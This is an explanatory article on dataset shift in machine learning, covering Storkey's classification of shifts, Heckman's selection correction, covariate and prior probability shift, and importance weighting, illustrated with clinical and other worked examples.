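# Dataset shift: which differences between training and deployment data matter

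## What it means for training and deployment data to differ

Dataset shift is a difference between the data used to build a predictive model and the data the model later has to work on. The term comes from machine learning, where programs derive their rules from examples, but economists and statisticians met the problem much earlier. Amos Storkey introduces it with practical questions in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. A camera company that wrote pattern-recognition software for its own cameras wants to sell it for other makes, and needs to know whether the differences between the cameras matter. A consultancy sells a network intrusion detector built from four-year-old data, and needs to know whether it still works and, if not, whether a small correction is enough or the analysis must be redone.

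Two cameras differ in many ways, but many of those differences may not affect what the software recognises. Four years of change in network attacks is more worrying, though some old patterns may persist. Storkey notes that textbook methods assume either that training and deployment data match or that a mismatch makes no difference.

A model receives an input, x (also called the covariates or features), and must predict a label, y. The training distribution describes the inputs and labels in the setting where the developer fits the model, and the deployment distribution describes them in the setting where people use it. Much of the literature calls these the "source" and "target" distributions.

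### Distributions and loss

*An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) uses the running example of a hospital that measures patients' cholesterol, x, and wants to predict heart disease, y. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of every combination of cholesterol level and outcome. The marginal distribution P(x) describes how common each cholesterol level is, regardless of outcome, and the marginal distribution P(y) gives the overall frequency of the disease. A conditional distribution describes only the patients who share a value of one variable. P(y|x) is the chance of disease among patients with a given cholesterol level, and P(x|y) is the spread of cholesterol levels among patients with the same outcome.

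A loss function puts a number on each mistake. The simplest one costs 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. If h is the model and ℓ the loss, the expected loss, or risk, is the average over the whole joint distribution:

R(h) = E[ℓ(h(x), y)]

We cannot compute this because we do not know P(x, y). Ordinary training, called "empirical risk minimisation", instead picks the model with the lowest average loss on n collected examples.

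Why should a low average on old examples promise anything about new ones? The usual answer rests on the assumption that all examples, past and future, are independent draws from one distribution. Kouw and Loog give a standard guarantee for a finite set H of candidate models: with probability at least 1 − δ, the true error exceeds the training error by no more than

√[(ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2n]

With a thousand candidates, ten thousand examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 2.3 percentage points. But it rests on Hoeffding's inequality, which only limits how far a sample average strays from its expectation under the distribution the sample came from. It does not limit how much that expectation differs under another distribution. A hundred times more training data would shrink the bound to 0.23 points but would not change the gap between training and deployment. *From Statistical to Causal Learning*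 (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) gives the example of a vision system that recognises cows reliably but may miss one standing on a beach, because cows and beaches rarely appeared together in its training pictures.

### Two ways to split one distribution

Any joint distribution of inputs and labels factorises in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y)

The two factorisations are equal for all data. Suppose that 10% of a clinic's patients have flu, and that 80% of those with flu and 10% of the others have a fever. This description uses the right-hand factorisation. Multiplying out gives the left-hand one, in which 17% of patients have a fever and 47% of those with a fever have flu. As long as the clinic's patients stay the same, it makes no difference which description a modeller uses. Most predictive models represent only P(y|x). Storkey explains that this is attractive when the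 inputs are always given, because the modeller need not describe their distribution and can use all the model's flexibility for prediction.

Now suppose an epidemic raises the share of patients with flu to 50%, while the disease causes fever as often as before. In the right-hand factorisation, only P(y) has changed. In the left-hand one, both factors have changed. P(x), the share of patients with a fever, is now 45%, and P(y|x), the chance of flu given fever, has risen from 47% to 89%. A model of P(y|x) that was correct in training is now wrong, even though flu itself works the same way.

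Which factor stays the same depends on how the data arose. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen imagine weather stations in Austria and Switzerland that record altitude and average temperature. The two countries have different distributions of altitude, but altitude affects temperature by much the same physics in both. A model that learns P(temperature|altitude) in one country should therefore transfer to the other. A model that learns P(altitude|temperature) should not, because that distribution also depends on how many high places there are.

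*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) turned this into a general distinction between problems where the input causes the label and problems where the label causes the input. The paper's example of the first kind is predicting splicing patterns (how a cell cuts and joins its genetic messages) from genomic sequences, where the basic mechanism may be the same across species whose sequences differ. Recognizing handwritten digits is an example of the second kind, because a person intends to write a 7 and that intention produces the image. In that case P(x|y) is the mechanism, and P(y|x) changes whenever some digits become more common.

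The argument explicitly assumes that the mechanism that turns cause into effect carries no information about the distribution of the cause, so a change in one gives no reason to expect a change in the other. This is plausible for the physics of mountain air but less obviously right for people and institutions. A bank that sees a new kind of applicant may well change its lending terms at the same time, so that both the distribution of the cause and the mechanism change. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen also hypothesize that small changes in a distribution usually affect only a few of its causal mechanisms.

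### Reading a causal graph

With more than two variables, it helps to draw the mechanisms as a causal graph. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one variable to another marks a direct causal effect. The graphs here contain no loops. If no unobserved variable affects more than one variable in the graph, the joint distribution is the product of each variable's distribution given its direct causes.

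A country's chocolate consumption, x, is correlated with its number of Nobel laureates per head, y. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen suggest economic conditions, represented here by wealth, z, as a common cause. The graph is then x ← z → y, and the joint distribution is P(z) P(x|z) P(y|z). Chocolate consumption predicts prizes because a country that eats a lot of chocolate is probably rich. But x and y are independent given z, so chocolate consumption doesn't help predict prizes among equally rich countries.

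One can read that independence off the drawing with a rule called d-separation, which *d-Separation Without Tears* (Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, 2000) sets out. The rule applies to every path between two variables, including paths that run against the arrows. A path through a chain (x → z → y) or a common cause (x ← z → y) transmits dependence unless z is known, in which case it is blocked. A path through a common effect (x → z ← y) is blocked unless z, or anything z influences, is known. When known variables block every path, the two variables are independent given the known ones. The rule for common effects matters particularly for data collection. If either of two independent faults can stop a car, then among stopped cars the absence of one fault makes the other more likely. A dataset that contains only stopped cars is already conditioned on whether the car stopped (z), even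 if nobody intended that.

The graph also tells a modeller what a change will do. Suppose a government subsidises chocolate. That alters P(x|z) and nothing else. A predictor based on wealth relies on P(y|z), which is as good as before. A predictor based on chocolate relies on

P(y|x) = Σ P(y|z) P(z|x), summed over z,

and since heavy chocolate consumption no longer indicates wealth to the same degree, P(z|x) has moved and taken P(y|x) with it. If nobody recorded wealth, z is an unobserved common cause, and the training data contain no sign that the chocolate predictor is fragile.

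A modeller who uses a causal graph must supply its arrows. A chain (A → B → C) and a common cause (A ← B → C) both imply only that A and C are independent given B, so tests of independence on passively collected data cannot tell them apart, however large the sample. Such tests can recover part of the structure, because common effects leave a distinctive pattern, and with stronger assumptions a modeller can recover more. The rest requires experiments or knowledge of the subject.

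### Neighbouring terms

Dataset shift means that the training and deployment data have different joint distributions. Several related terms refer to possible responses to it, and they differ mainly in the data they assume is available. Another of Kouw and Loog's examples, a hospital that installs a new MRI scanner, is useful for comparing them. The hospital's existing software was trained on hand-annotated images from older machines, and the new scanner's images look different.

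If the hospital adjusts the software using images from the new scanner, which usually lack annotations, it is doing domain adaptation. If the scanner has not arrived yet, and the developers can only train on data from several older machines and hope the software will work on the next one, the task is domain generalisation. Each machine then counts as an environment, meaning one setting that generates data. Transfer learning is the broadest of these terms. Kouw and Loog use it even for cases where the kind of input or the set of labels changes, such as applying knowledge from images to text, and treat domain adaptation as the special case in which only the probabilities differ. Storkey instead defines transfer learning as using many earlier environments to help in a new one, and dataset shift as the narrower task of relating (usually) two similar environments. Usage has never been uniform,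 so it is safer to check what data a method needs than to rely on its name.

### From Heckman to the 2009 volume

The economist James Heckman studied a version of this problem in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (1977), a working paper that *Econometrica* published in revised form in 1979. Economists can observe wages only for women who have jobs. Heckman wrote one equation for the wage and another for whether the wage is observed, each with its own error term for everything unmeasured. If the two error terms are independent, a regression on the working women still recovers the wage equation for all women, and the only drawback is a smaller sample. If they are correlated, the regression omits a term, and things that only influence whether a woman works, such as having children, can appear to influence what she would earn. For normally distributed errors, Heckman showed how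 to estimate the missing term and add it to the regression. He applied the method to American survey data on women aged 30 to 44 and, using the same selected sample, found evidence of selection bias in the equations for hours worked but little in those for hourly wages.

The term "covariate shift", meaning a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays fixed, comes from Hidetoshi Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). Shimodaira showed that reweighting the training examples to resemble the deployment inputs improves predictions in large samples when no model in the chosen family matches the true P(y|x), but that unweighted fitting is best when one does.

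In December 2006 Joaquin Quiñonero-Candela, Masashi Sugiyama, Anton Schwaighofer and Neil Lawrence organised a workshop, *Learning when test and training inputs have different distributions*, at the NIPS conference in Whistler. Its announcement concentrated on covariate shift. One attendee wrote a sceptical blog post, *Learning when test and train inputs have different distributions* (2007), reporting that P(x) and P(y|x) both changed in the problems they had met, and that most of the practical results used unrealistic data. The post gives the example of an insurer that knows the claims only of people to whom it sold policies, and treats Heckman's problem and covariate shift as the same thing, though the two can differ. If the insurer chose its customers purely on recorded inputs, P(y|x) is the same for customers and applicants, and the problem is covariate shift. If an agent also used an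 unrecorded impression that helped predict claims, customers and rejected applicants with identical records carry different risks, and the problem is Heckman's.

The post reports that the theorist Shai Ben-David called the assumption of a constant P(y|x) vacuous, because one can always add an input that records which distribution an example came from, and then a single P(y|x) covers both. That is true, but no training example has the deployment value of the added input, so the training data give no information about the part of P(y|x) that applies in deployment. A constant P(y|x) is useful only if there is also some overlap between the inputs of the two distributions.

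The 2009 volume grew out of the workshop. In its preface, Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues widened the subject from covariate shift to any change in the joint distribution. In his chapter, Storkey sorted these changes by cause.

### When a difference raises the loss

With the loss written out, it is easy to see how a difference in data can fail to matter. For a fixed model h,

R_deployment(h) − R_training(h) = Σ ℓ(h(x), y) [P_deployment(x, y) − P_training(x, y)],

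summed over all combinations of x and y. The differences in brackets add up to zero, because both distributions total one. Moving probability between cases that the model handles equally well therefore changes nothing, and the loss rises only if, on balance, probability moves towards cases on which the model does worse.

In the clinic example, the effect of a shift on error depends on its direction and on which variables change. In ordinary times a patient with a fever has a 47% chance of flu, so the rule with the fewest errors is to declare everybody free of flu, which is wrong for 10% of patients. In the epidemic that rule is wrong for 50%. The best rule for the epidemic, which diagnoses flu in everyone with a fever, would be wrong for 15%, so 35 points of the 40-point increase come from using an outdated rule and 5 from the problem having become harder. If flu had instead fallen to 5%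 of patients, which is the same kind of shift, the old rule's error would have halved. If the only change had been that the clinic's patients were older, and age was unrelated to flu or fever, the recorded inputs would look very different but the error would still be 10%.

A shift matters when it raises the deployed model's loss, and most differences between two datasets need not do so. The practical questions are which differences will, and how much of this anyone can know before deployment.

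## Storkey's classification of shifts by how the data arose

To compute how much a shift will raise the loss, a developer needs the joint distribution of inputs and labels in deployment, but deployment labels are rarely available when the developer must decide whether to use a model. Storkey's chapter instead uses knowledge of how the data arose. The developer draws that process as a causal graph and asks which part will differ in deployment. Each kind of shift in the chapter is a change to one part of the graph while the rest stays the same. The developer can reuse the unchanged parts and has to re-estimate only the part that changed, so the kind of shift largely determines the remedy.

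| Kind of shift | How the data arise | What differs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple covariate shift | x → y | P(x) | Often none |
| Prior probability shift | y → x | P(y) | Adjust predictions to the new label frequencies |
| Sample selection bias | x → y, and both affect a selection variable v | Training data contain only cases with v = 1 | Model the selection |
| Imbalanced data | The same, but the developer chooses the selection | Training data contain extra cases of a rare label | Undo the known selection |
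| Domain shift | A hidden x0 produces both y and the recorded x | The map from x0 to x | Estimate the map and convert the inputs |
| Source component shift | A hidden source s affects both x and y | The proportions or strengths of the sources | Estimate the new proportions or strengths |

The weather stations in Austria and Switzerland are a case of simple covariate shift, in which a correct model of P(y|x) needs no adjustment. The flu epidemic is a case of prior probability shift, and so is a rise in the share of spam in somebody's email. If a spam filter models the words of spam and of ordinary mail separately, its developer can keep both models and only has to put the new P(y) into Bayes' rule.

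### Selection that depends on the label

In sample selection bias, some process removes cases from the training data at a rate that depends on the label. Storkey gives several examples. A roadside speed survey includes too many fast drivers, because they pass the checkpoint more often. Sensors tend to fail in conditions that would produce extreme readings. People who clean a set of handwritten characters may throw out the illegible ones, and some characters are illegible more often than others.

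The graph has the usual arrow from x to y, plus arrows from both to a selection variable v, which is 1 if a case enters the training data and 0 if not. Deployment cases follow P(x, y), while training cases follow

P_training(x, y) = P(x, y|v=1) = P(v=1|x, y) P(x, y) / P(v=1).

For the conditional distribution that a predictive model learns, this gives

P_training(y|x) = P(y|x) × P(v=1|x, y) / P(v=1|x).

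Suppose x is rainfall and y is whether a river floods. After a certain amount of rain, the river floods 20% of the time. The gauge survives 90% of the storms that cause no flood but only 50% of those that do. For every 100 such storms, the data will contain 72 without a flood and 10 with one, so a model trained on them learns a flood probability of 12%. More data from the same gauge would reduce the variance of this estimate but not its bias.

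If selection depends only on x, the last fraction in the formula equals 1 and P(y|x) does not change. Tasche (2022), in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, proved the converse, that selection produces covariate shift only if it is independent of the label among cases with the same input. One could in principle undo any other selection by dividing by P(v=1|x, y), but Tasche points out that estimating this probability separately for each label requires the labels of the cases that were not selected.

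Some selection does not harm the decisions a model supports. In the flood example, "no flood" is the most likely outcome whether the probability of a flood is 20% or 12%, so a yes-or-no classifier that minimises errors would give the same answer, although anyone who used the probability to price insurance would lose money. Matthias Hein's chapter in the book edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues derives the conditions under which selection leaves the best classifier unchanged.

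In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) sort selection by what it depends on. Selection at random causes no shift. Selection on x alone can cause covariate shift, selection on y alone can cause prior probability shift, and selection on both can cause any kind. Selection on x alone is fairly easy to handle if the excluded inputs are on file. For example, a lender knows who defaulted only among the people it lent to, but it usually keeps every application. It can train a classifier to estimate P(v=1|x), the chance that an applicant with given details got a loan, and weight each borrower by the inverse of that chance. This fails if the lender has a fixed rule of turning down every applicant of some type, because there are no borrowers of that type to weight.

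### Heckman's correction

Heckman's method deals with the harder case, in which selection depends on the outcome even among people with the same recorded details. His two equations can be written as

y = β₁·x₁ + u₁

selected if β₂·x₂ + u₂ > 0

In the wage example, y is the wage, x₁ contains the recorded details that affect wages, and x₂ contains those that affect whether a woman works. The error terms u₁ and u₂ represent the unmeasured influences on wages and on working, respectively. Both errors average zero over the whole population, but they may not among women who work. A woman who works even though her recorded details make employment unlikely probably has a high u₂. If the two errors are correlated, the expected value of her u₁ also differs from zero.

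With normally distributed errors and u₂ scaled to have variance 1, the average of u₁ among selected people with given x₂ is ρσλ. Here ρ is the correlation between the error terms, σ is the standard deviation of u₁, and

λ = φ(β₂·x₂) / Φ(β₂·x₂),

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ the cumulative probability. For someone with a 50% chance of selection λ is about 0.80, and for someone with a 95% chance about 0.11. The method first estimates β₂ from everybody, selected or not, and computes λ for each selected person. It then regresses y on x₁ and λ together. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ and absorbs the bias that would otherwise distort β₁.

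The correction relies on strong assumptions, and Moreno-Torres and colleagues collect the main objections to it. If the same variables drive both selection and outcome, λ nearly duplicates predictors already in the regression, and the method can barely separate bias from real effect. It works best with a variable that affects selection but does not directly affect the outcome. In the wage example, having children could be that variable, provided it does not change what a woman could earn. If the selection equation fits badly, the corrected estimates can be worse than uncorrected ones. Zadrozny and Elkan extended the idea to other classifiers by training one model to predict selection and using its output as an input to another that predicts the label. Their version has no theoretical guarantee, though it did well in a real application.

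### Imbalance that the developer creates

Fraudulent card payments are rare, so a random sample containing many of them would consist almost entirely of legitimate payments. In such cases, developers often discard most examples of the common class to save computation and give the rare class more influence. Storkey classifies this as a separate kind of shift. It is mathematically the same as selection bias, except that the developer chose the selection probabilities and so knows them.

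Suppose one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, and the developer keeps every fraud but only 1% of the legitimate payments. Fraud now makes up about 9% of the training data. Selection has multiplied the odds of fraud at every input by 100, and dividing the predicted odds by 100 corrects for this. If the model gives a payment a 90% chance of being fraudulent, the correction reduces the odds from 9 to 1 to 0.09 to 1, a probability of about 8%. If the developer also discarded payments according to their inputs, the same correction works with P(v=1|x, y) in place of P(v=1|y).

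This correction needs no data from deployment, but the developer has to remember to make it. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, warn that routine training choices can unintentionally introduce the same shift. For example, developers of software that outlines tumours may train only on patches of each scan that contain tumour, so tumour makes up a far larger share of the training data than of any whole scan.

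### A change in measurement

Domain shift occurs when the model's input represents the same facts differently. Storkey assumes that the label depends on a hidden variable x0, such as a price adjusted for inflation, which describes the case in fixed terms. The model receives only x = f(x0), and the map f differs between training and deployment.

Suppose a hospital buys thermometers that read one degree too high. A reading of 38 °C now comes from a patient at 37 °C. This changes the distribution of readings and the chance of infection at any given reading, even though the patients and their infections have not changed. Weighting the training data towards high readings would not help, because training patients with a reading of 38 °C really did have a fever. Subtracting one degree from each new reading solves the problem.

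Often nobody knows the size of the error, so the developer has to infer the map from the two sets of inputs. Storkey's example is gamma correction in photography. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a camera or editing program may raise every pixel's value to some power γ. With γ = 2.2, a mid-grey of 0.5 becomes 0.22. Given two photographs of similar scenes, the developer can search for the γ that makes their brightness distributions most similar, without matching individual pixels.

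That only works if the scenes are similar. If a second hospital's patients have higher temperatures because they are sicker, shifting the readings until the averages agree would erase a real difference. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) separates the process that generates the true values in a population from the "materialization" process that turns them into recorded data. A change in either process can shift the recorded inputs, so it may not be possible to tell from the inputs alone which one changed.

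Castro and colleagues adapted Storkey's idea to medical scans, replacing x0 with the patient's unobserved anatomy. They call a change of scanner or scanning protocol an "acquisition shift" and a change in patients' ages or diets a "population shift". Radiologists commonly deal with changes of scanner by aligning images, resampling them to one resolution and standardising their brightness. These steps can undo a change of scale but cannot restore detail that a weaker scanner did not record.

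### A change in the mix of sources

Storkey suggests that source component shift may be the most common kind. In this shift, the data come from several sources with different characteristics, and the contribution of each source varies. For example, a retailer may sell one product from several factories and change its suppliers, or traffic on a university network may depend on which groups of students are on campus. In the graph, a hidden source s has arrows to both x and y. Storkey describes three variants, which differ in how the sources combine.

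In mixture component shift, every case comes from exactly one source, though nobody records which:

P(x, y) = Σ P(s) P(x, y|s), summed over s.

The distribution P(x, y|s) for each source s stays fixed while the proportions P(s) change. Suppose 2% of parts from factory A fail and 10% of those from factory B. If B's share rises from 20% to 60%, the overall failure rate rises from 3.6% to 6.8%. If the recorded inputs don't indicate the factory, the failure rate rises in the same way at every x, and the old model underestimates it. But if some input, such as the finish of the metal, identifies the factory perfectly, P(y|x) doesn't change. Storkey notes that sources are easiest to separate in cases like this, where there is the least need to separate them.

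Factor component shift concerns influences that act together on every case. A common form is

P(x, y) = (1/Z) exp(Σ α_k Φ_k(x, y)), summed over k,

where Φ_k describes the form of an influence, α_k its strength, and Z makes the probabilities total one. The forms stay the same and the strengths change. Party loyalty and worry about prices might both shape how people vote in every election, for instance, with prices counting for more in a recession.

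In mixing component shift, each observation is an average over many members of the sources. For example, if homes with electric heating use 8 kilowatts at −5 °C and other homes use 1, a district's average demand per home is 2.75 kilowatts when a quarter of its homes have electric heating and 4.5 when half do. Because each observation combines both groups, a developer can't separate them by clustering the data, and must work out the proportions from the averages or from outside information, such as a housing survey.

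Selection bias can be rewritten as mixture component shift by grouping cases with the same probability of selection and treating each group as a source, s. Because every case in a group is equally likely to enter the training data, selection changes the proportions of the groups but not P(x, y|s). In the river example, storms without floods form one group and storms with floods the other. They make up 80% and 20% of storms in reality, but 88% and 12% of those in the data.

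Storkey still separates source component shift, which is a change in what causes the data, from selection bias, which is a change in how people collect them. Factories exist however anyone collects the data, but the groups in the rewritten version exist only because the gauge fails, and a sturdier gauge would eliminate them. A developer has some reason to expect real sources to behave the same way in the next setting, but has no such reason for groups defined by one instrument's weakness.

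### The two-source method and its risk

Storkey works out one remedy in detail, for mixture component shift with two sources. It uses Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over smooth functions and give predictions with a measure of uncertainty. Each source has its own function from x to y and its own distribution of inputs. From the training data and the unlabeled deployment inputs, the method estimates how the proportions of the sources have changed and the probability that each case came from each source. It then fits each source's function to the training examples, weighting each example by the probability that it came from that source. To make a prediction, it combines the two functions according to the sources' proportions in deployment.

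The method can work only if the inputs carry some information about the source. It also assumes that there is a shift to model. Storkey warns that modelling a shift that is absent may give worse results than ignoring the possibility. A flexible two-source model can treat a chance difference between two samples as a second source, which leaves fewer examples for learning each function. Storkey therefore treats deciding whether a shift has happened as part of the modelling problem.

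### Classifying by what changed

Three years after the book appeared, Moreno-Torres and colleagues tried to standardise the field's vocabulary. They found at least six names for dataset shift in general, and one paper that had defined covariate shift as a change in P(y|x), the opposite of its usual meaning. Their scheme classifies shifts by the causal direction between inputs and labels, and then by which factor changed. Covariate shift can occur only where inputs cause labels, and prior probability shift only where labels cause inputs. If only the mechanism changes, which is P(y|x) in the first case and P(x|y) in the second, they call it "concept shift", a category that Storkey's list lacks. They describe it as the hardest kind of shift that anyone had tackled. Other authors usually reserve the term for a change in P(y|x). Storkey lists selection bias as a kind of shift, but this scheme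 treats it as a cause that can produce several kinds, as can a change of time or place.

The scheme depends on the causal direction, which is not always obvious. Moreno-Torres and colleagues say that in card fraud the inputs cause the label, because a user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. One could as easily say that a thief having the card causes the unusual purchases. Castro and colleagues propose a useful test for images, which is to ask whether the label would have been different if someone had edited the image beforehand. A dermatologist who rates a mole from a photograph might have rated an edited photograph differently, so there the image causes the label. If the label for the same photograph came from a biopsy, the edit would not have changed it, so there the disease causes the image. Labels taken from a radiologist's report are harder to classify, since the radiologist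 may also have seen the patient's blood tests.

Classifying shifts by the factor that changed also loses some of the usefulness of Storkey's version. The faulty thermometers change both P(x) and P(y|x). Moreno-Torres and colleagues put such simultaneous changes in a residual category that they considered "impossible to solve", but anyone who knows about the thermometers can solve this one by subtracting their error. The term "concept shift" likewise describes a change in the relation between input and label but not its cause, which leaves no obvious remedy.

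### Covariate and prior shift together

Some researchers have tried to cover more than one change while keeping the mathematics manageable. He, Yang and Wang (2022), in *Domain Adaptation with Factorizable Joint Shift*, consider the ratio of the deployment distribution to the training distribution for every pair of input and label, and assume that it splits into a part for each:

P_deployment(x, y) / P_training(x, y) = U(x) V(y).

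Covariate shift is the special case in which V is constant, and prior probability shift is the case in which U is constant. In their example, a model trained on a hospital's records must predict health from wealth in the general population, but the records over-represent both rich people and unhealthy people.

He and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data that fit this description. They measured error by negative log-likelihood, which is lower for better predictions. A model trained on the hospital data scored 0.765, and one trained on labelled data from the general population scored 0.600. Four corrections designed for other kinds of shift scored between 0.771 and 0.773, slightly worse than the uncorrected hospital model. The new method scored 0.626 without labels from the general population.

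That result depends heavily on an extra assumption that U takes only a few distinct values. He and his colleagues added it because the method could otherwise explain any change in the inputs by setting V to 1, which amounts to assuming covariate shift. In their artificial data, the true U had exactly two values, one for the rich and one for the poor, so the assumption suited the test unusually well.

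Tasche showed that the basic assumption establishes little without such help. In the clinic example, 10% of patients had flu and 17% had a fever. If the share with a fever rises to 45%, the share with flu must be 50% under prior probability shift and 22.5% under covariate shift. Under factorizable joint shift, Tasche's result for two classes implies that any share of patients with flu between 0 and 100% fits the data. With two classes, the assumption still rules out a change in the relation between x and y that leaves both P(x) and P(y) as they were.

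*Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) extends the analysis to numerical labels and, following an observation by Dong and colleagues, gives the assumption a more intuitive meaning. Every factorizable joint shift is equivalent to a prior probability shift followed by a covariate shift, or the reverse. For instance, an epidemic would raise the share of patients with flu, and then local doctors might send more people with fevers to the clinic. This makes it easier to judge whether the assumption fits a setting, but to apply it the developer still needs some deployment labels or an outside estimate of how common the disease is.

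### One pattern with several causes

Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, return to Storkey's question of where a shift comes from. They open with a fictional hospital that adopts a sepsis model built at another hospital and finds it inaccurate. Investigators see that the inputs are distributed differently from those in the training data and reweight that data, which barely helps. They then discover that the two hospitals use different monitoring equipment, and the solution is to recalibrate the measurements. In Storkey's terms, the investigators had treated a domain shift as a covariate shift.

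Butler and colleagues sort clinical shifts into three groups by origin:

- Population shifts change who the patients are. A model developed on hospital admissions may be poorly calibrated in general practice, where patients tend to be at an earlier stage of disease.
- Exposure, selection and observation shifts change how institutions treat, choose and record patients. A model may learn from body mass index measured in a clinic and then receive figures that patients report themselves. More sensitive tests can move patients from one recorded stage of cancer to another without any change in their health.
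- Definition shifts change the meaning of a record. When the criteria for sepsis changed from Sepsis-2 to Sepsis-3, the emphasis moved from signs of inflammation to organ dysfunction, so the label covered a different set of patients. Until April 2020 COVID-19 had no diagnosis code of its own, and hospitals recorded cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome.

The groups overlap, and Butler and colleagues offer them as an aid to finding causes. They mainly argue that the pattern in the data is not enough to identify the cause. P(y|x) may change because the disease now behaves differently, because an unrecorded common cause has become more frequent, or because the hospital has begun to admit different patients. Adapting to a new disease mechanism needs new labelled data. A more frequent common cause is essentially Storkey's mixture component shift, and estimating the new proportions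 may be enough. Adapting to a change in admissions needs a model of who gets admitted.

I found no experiments comparing the remedies to support this argument, and the sepsis example is hypothetical, but the thermometer arithmetic is enough to establish the logical point.

*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) takes a similar approach to data that arrive over time. It classifies shifts by which mechanism changed, and it comes with a program that generates artificial data streams by altering chosen mechanisms. Because researchers would know the cause of each shift, they could use these streams to check whether a remedy works for the cause it is meant to address.

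### Changes outside the scheme

Each of Storkey's six kinds of shift is a single change, but real settings often combine several. Castro and colleagues describe a prostate cancer model trained on high-resolution scans of mostly younger men and then used on scans of older men from ordinary scanners. Anatomy and image quality change together, and a model exposed to both kinds of data could wrongly learn that image quality predicts cancer. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought simultaneous changes were rarer than single ones, while Butler and colleagues think they are the norm in healthcare, but neither paper counts how often they occur. A graph can include several changing parts, but each remedy in Storkey's list relies on the rest of the graph staying fixed, so applying the remedies one after another may not work.

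The kind of shift also does not determine its size. Butler and colleagues point out that many different strategies work well when a shift is weak. They add that some changes in hospitals, such as new policy targets or professional habits, may be impossible to describe with a graph.

The graphs also contain no node for the predictive model, although its use can change the data. Moreno-Torres and colleagues discuss spam filters and intrusion detectors, whose opponents study what gets caught and change their behaviour to avoid it. These changes can produce any kind of shift, and retraining on the new data gives the opponents a new filter to study. Even without an opponent, a model's use can change the data. If doctors treat patients early because a model flagged them as at risk of sepsis, fewer of them will develop it, and a model retrained on the hospital's later records may learn that the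 warning signs are harmless.

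## Changes in the inputs alone, and when they do no harm

Storkey's example of simple covariate shift is a model that predicts whether a person will develop lung cancer within five years, y, from recent smoking habits, x. A public smoking ban then reduces how much people smoke. The deployment inputs now differ from the training inputs, but somebody who still smokes twenty cigarettes a day runs the same risk as before. A model that has P(y|x) right for every set of habits therefore needs no change, and will correctly predict fewer cancers overall.

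A learning method shares this property only if the positions of unlabelled inputs don't affect its predictions elsewhere. Storkey points out that Gaussian processes meet this condition. A Gaussian process gives a joint distribution for a function's values at any set of inputs, and these distributions are consistent with one another. Summing one person out of the distribution for a hundred people gives exactly the distribution for the other ninety-nine, so adding a new person's habits without the outcome doesn't change the prediction for anyone else.

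The support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest gap between two classes, lacks this consistency. Its loss is 0 for an example on the correct side of the gap and rises linearly from there, reaching 1 on the boundary and 2 at the far edge. It can be read as a probability model by making each label's probability proportional to e^(−loss). The two labels' values should then have the same total at every input, but the total is 2e^(−1) ≈ 0.74 on the boundary and 1 + e^(−2) ≈ 1.14 at the edge of the gap. A valid joint distribution has to account for the difference through P(x), by making inputs rarer near the boundary. The positions of the inputs are then evidence about the position of the boundary, so a change in P(x) is relevant to the model. This applies only to the probabilistic interpretation, since training an ordinary support vector machine doesn't use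 the deployment inputs.

The argument also depends on which inputs the developer records. Suppose the five-year risk is 1% for light smokers and 3% for heavy smokers, and the ban raises the share of light smokers among all smokers from 50% to 80%. A model that receives full smoking habits still predicts the right risks. If the input is only "smoker" or "non-smoker", the risk for a smoker falls from 2% to 1.4%, so P(y|x) has changed. Tasche (2022) proved in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* that, when the two distributions overlap, P(y|x) for a reduced set of inputs stays the same under every covariate shift only if that set keeps all the information about the label that the full set had. Under prior probability shift, P(x|y) stays the same even after the inputs are reduced. The ban may also change P(y|x) by reducing the smoke that non-smokers breathe at work, which few medical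 records include.

### When the model is too simple

Storkey's argument assumes that the model can represent the true P(y|x). A family of models is misspecified if none of its members can represent it, and Shimodaira's case for weighting concerns such families. A misspecified model has to make errors on some inputs, and ordinary training concentrates them on inputs that are rare in the training data but may be common in deployment.

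The remedy follows from rewriting the deployment loss. Under covariate shift P(y|x) is the same in both distributions, so

R_deployment(h) = Σ ℓ(h(x), y) P(y|x) P_deployment(x)

= Σ w(x) ℓ(h(x), y) P(y|x) P_training(x),

where w(x) = P_deployment(x) / P_training(x).

The second line is an average over the training distribution, so a developer can estimate it from n labelled training examples:

(1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ).

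The ratio w(x) is called the importance weight. Estimating it requires inputs from deployment but no labels. A common method is to train a classifier to tell deployment inputs from training inputs. If the two samples are the same size and the classifier estimates that an input has probability p of coming from deployment, the estimated weight is p/(1 − p).

For example, suppose y is exactly x², and a developer fits a straight line to the training data by least squares. The training inputs are split equally among 0, 1 and 2, and the deployment inputs equally between 0 and 1.

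| x | Truth | Ordinary line, y = 2x − 1/3 | Weighted line, y = x | Occurs in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/3 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 5/3 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | 4 | 11/3 | 2 | No |

The ordinary line has squared errors of 1/9, 4/9 and 1/9 at x = 0, 1 and 2. Its mean squared error is 2/9 in training and 5/18 in deployment. The weights are (1/2)/(1/3) = 3/2 at 0 and 1, and zero at 2. Averaging the line's three training errors with these weights gives 5/18, the same as its deployment error. Minimising the weighted average gives the line y = x, which has no error in deployment but a squared error of 4 at x = 2. If inputs of 2 come back, the weighted line will do far worse on them than the ordinary one.

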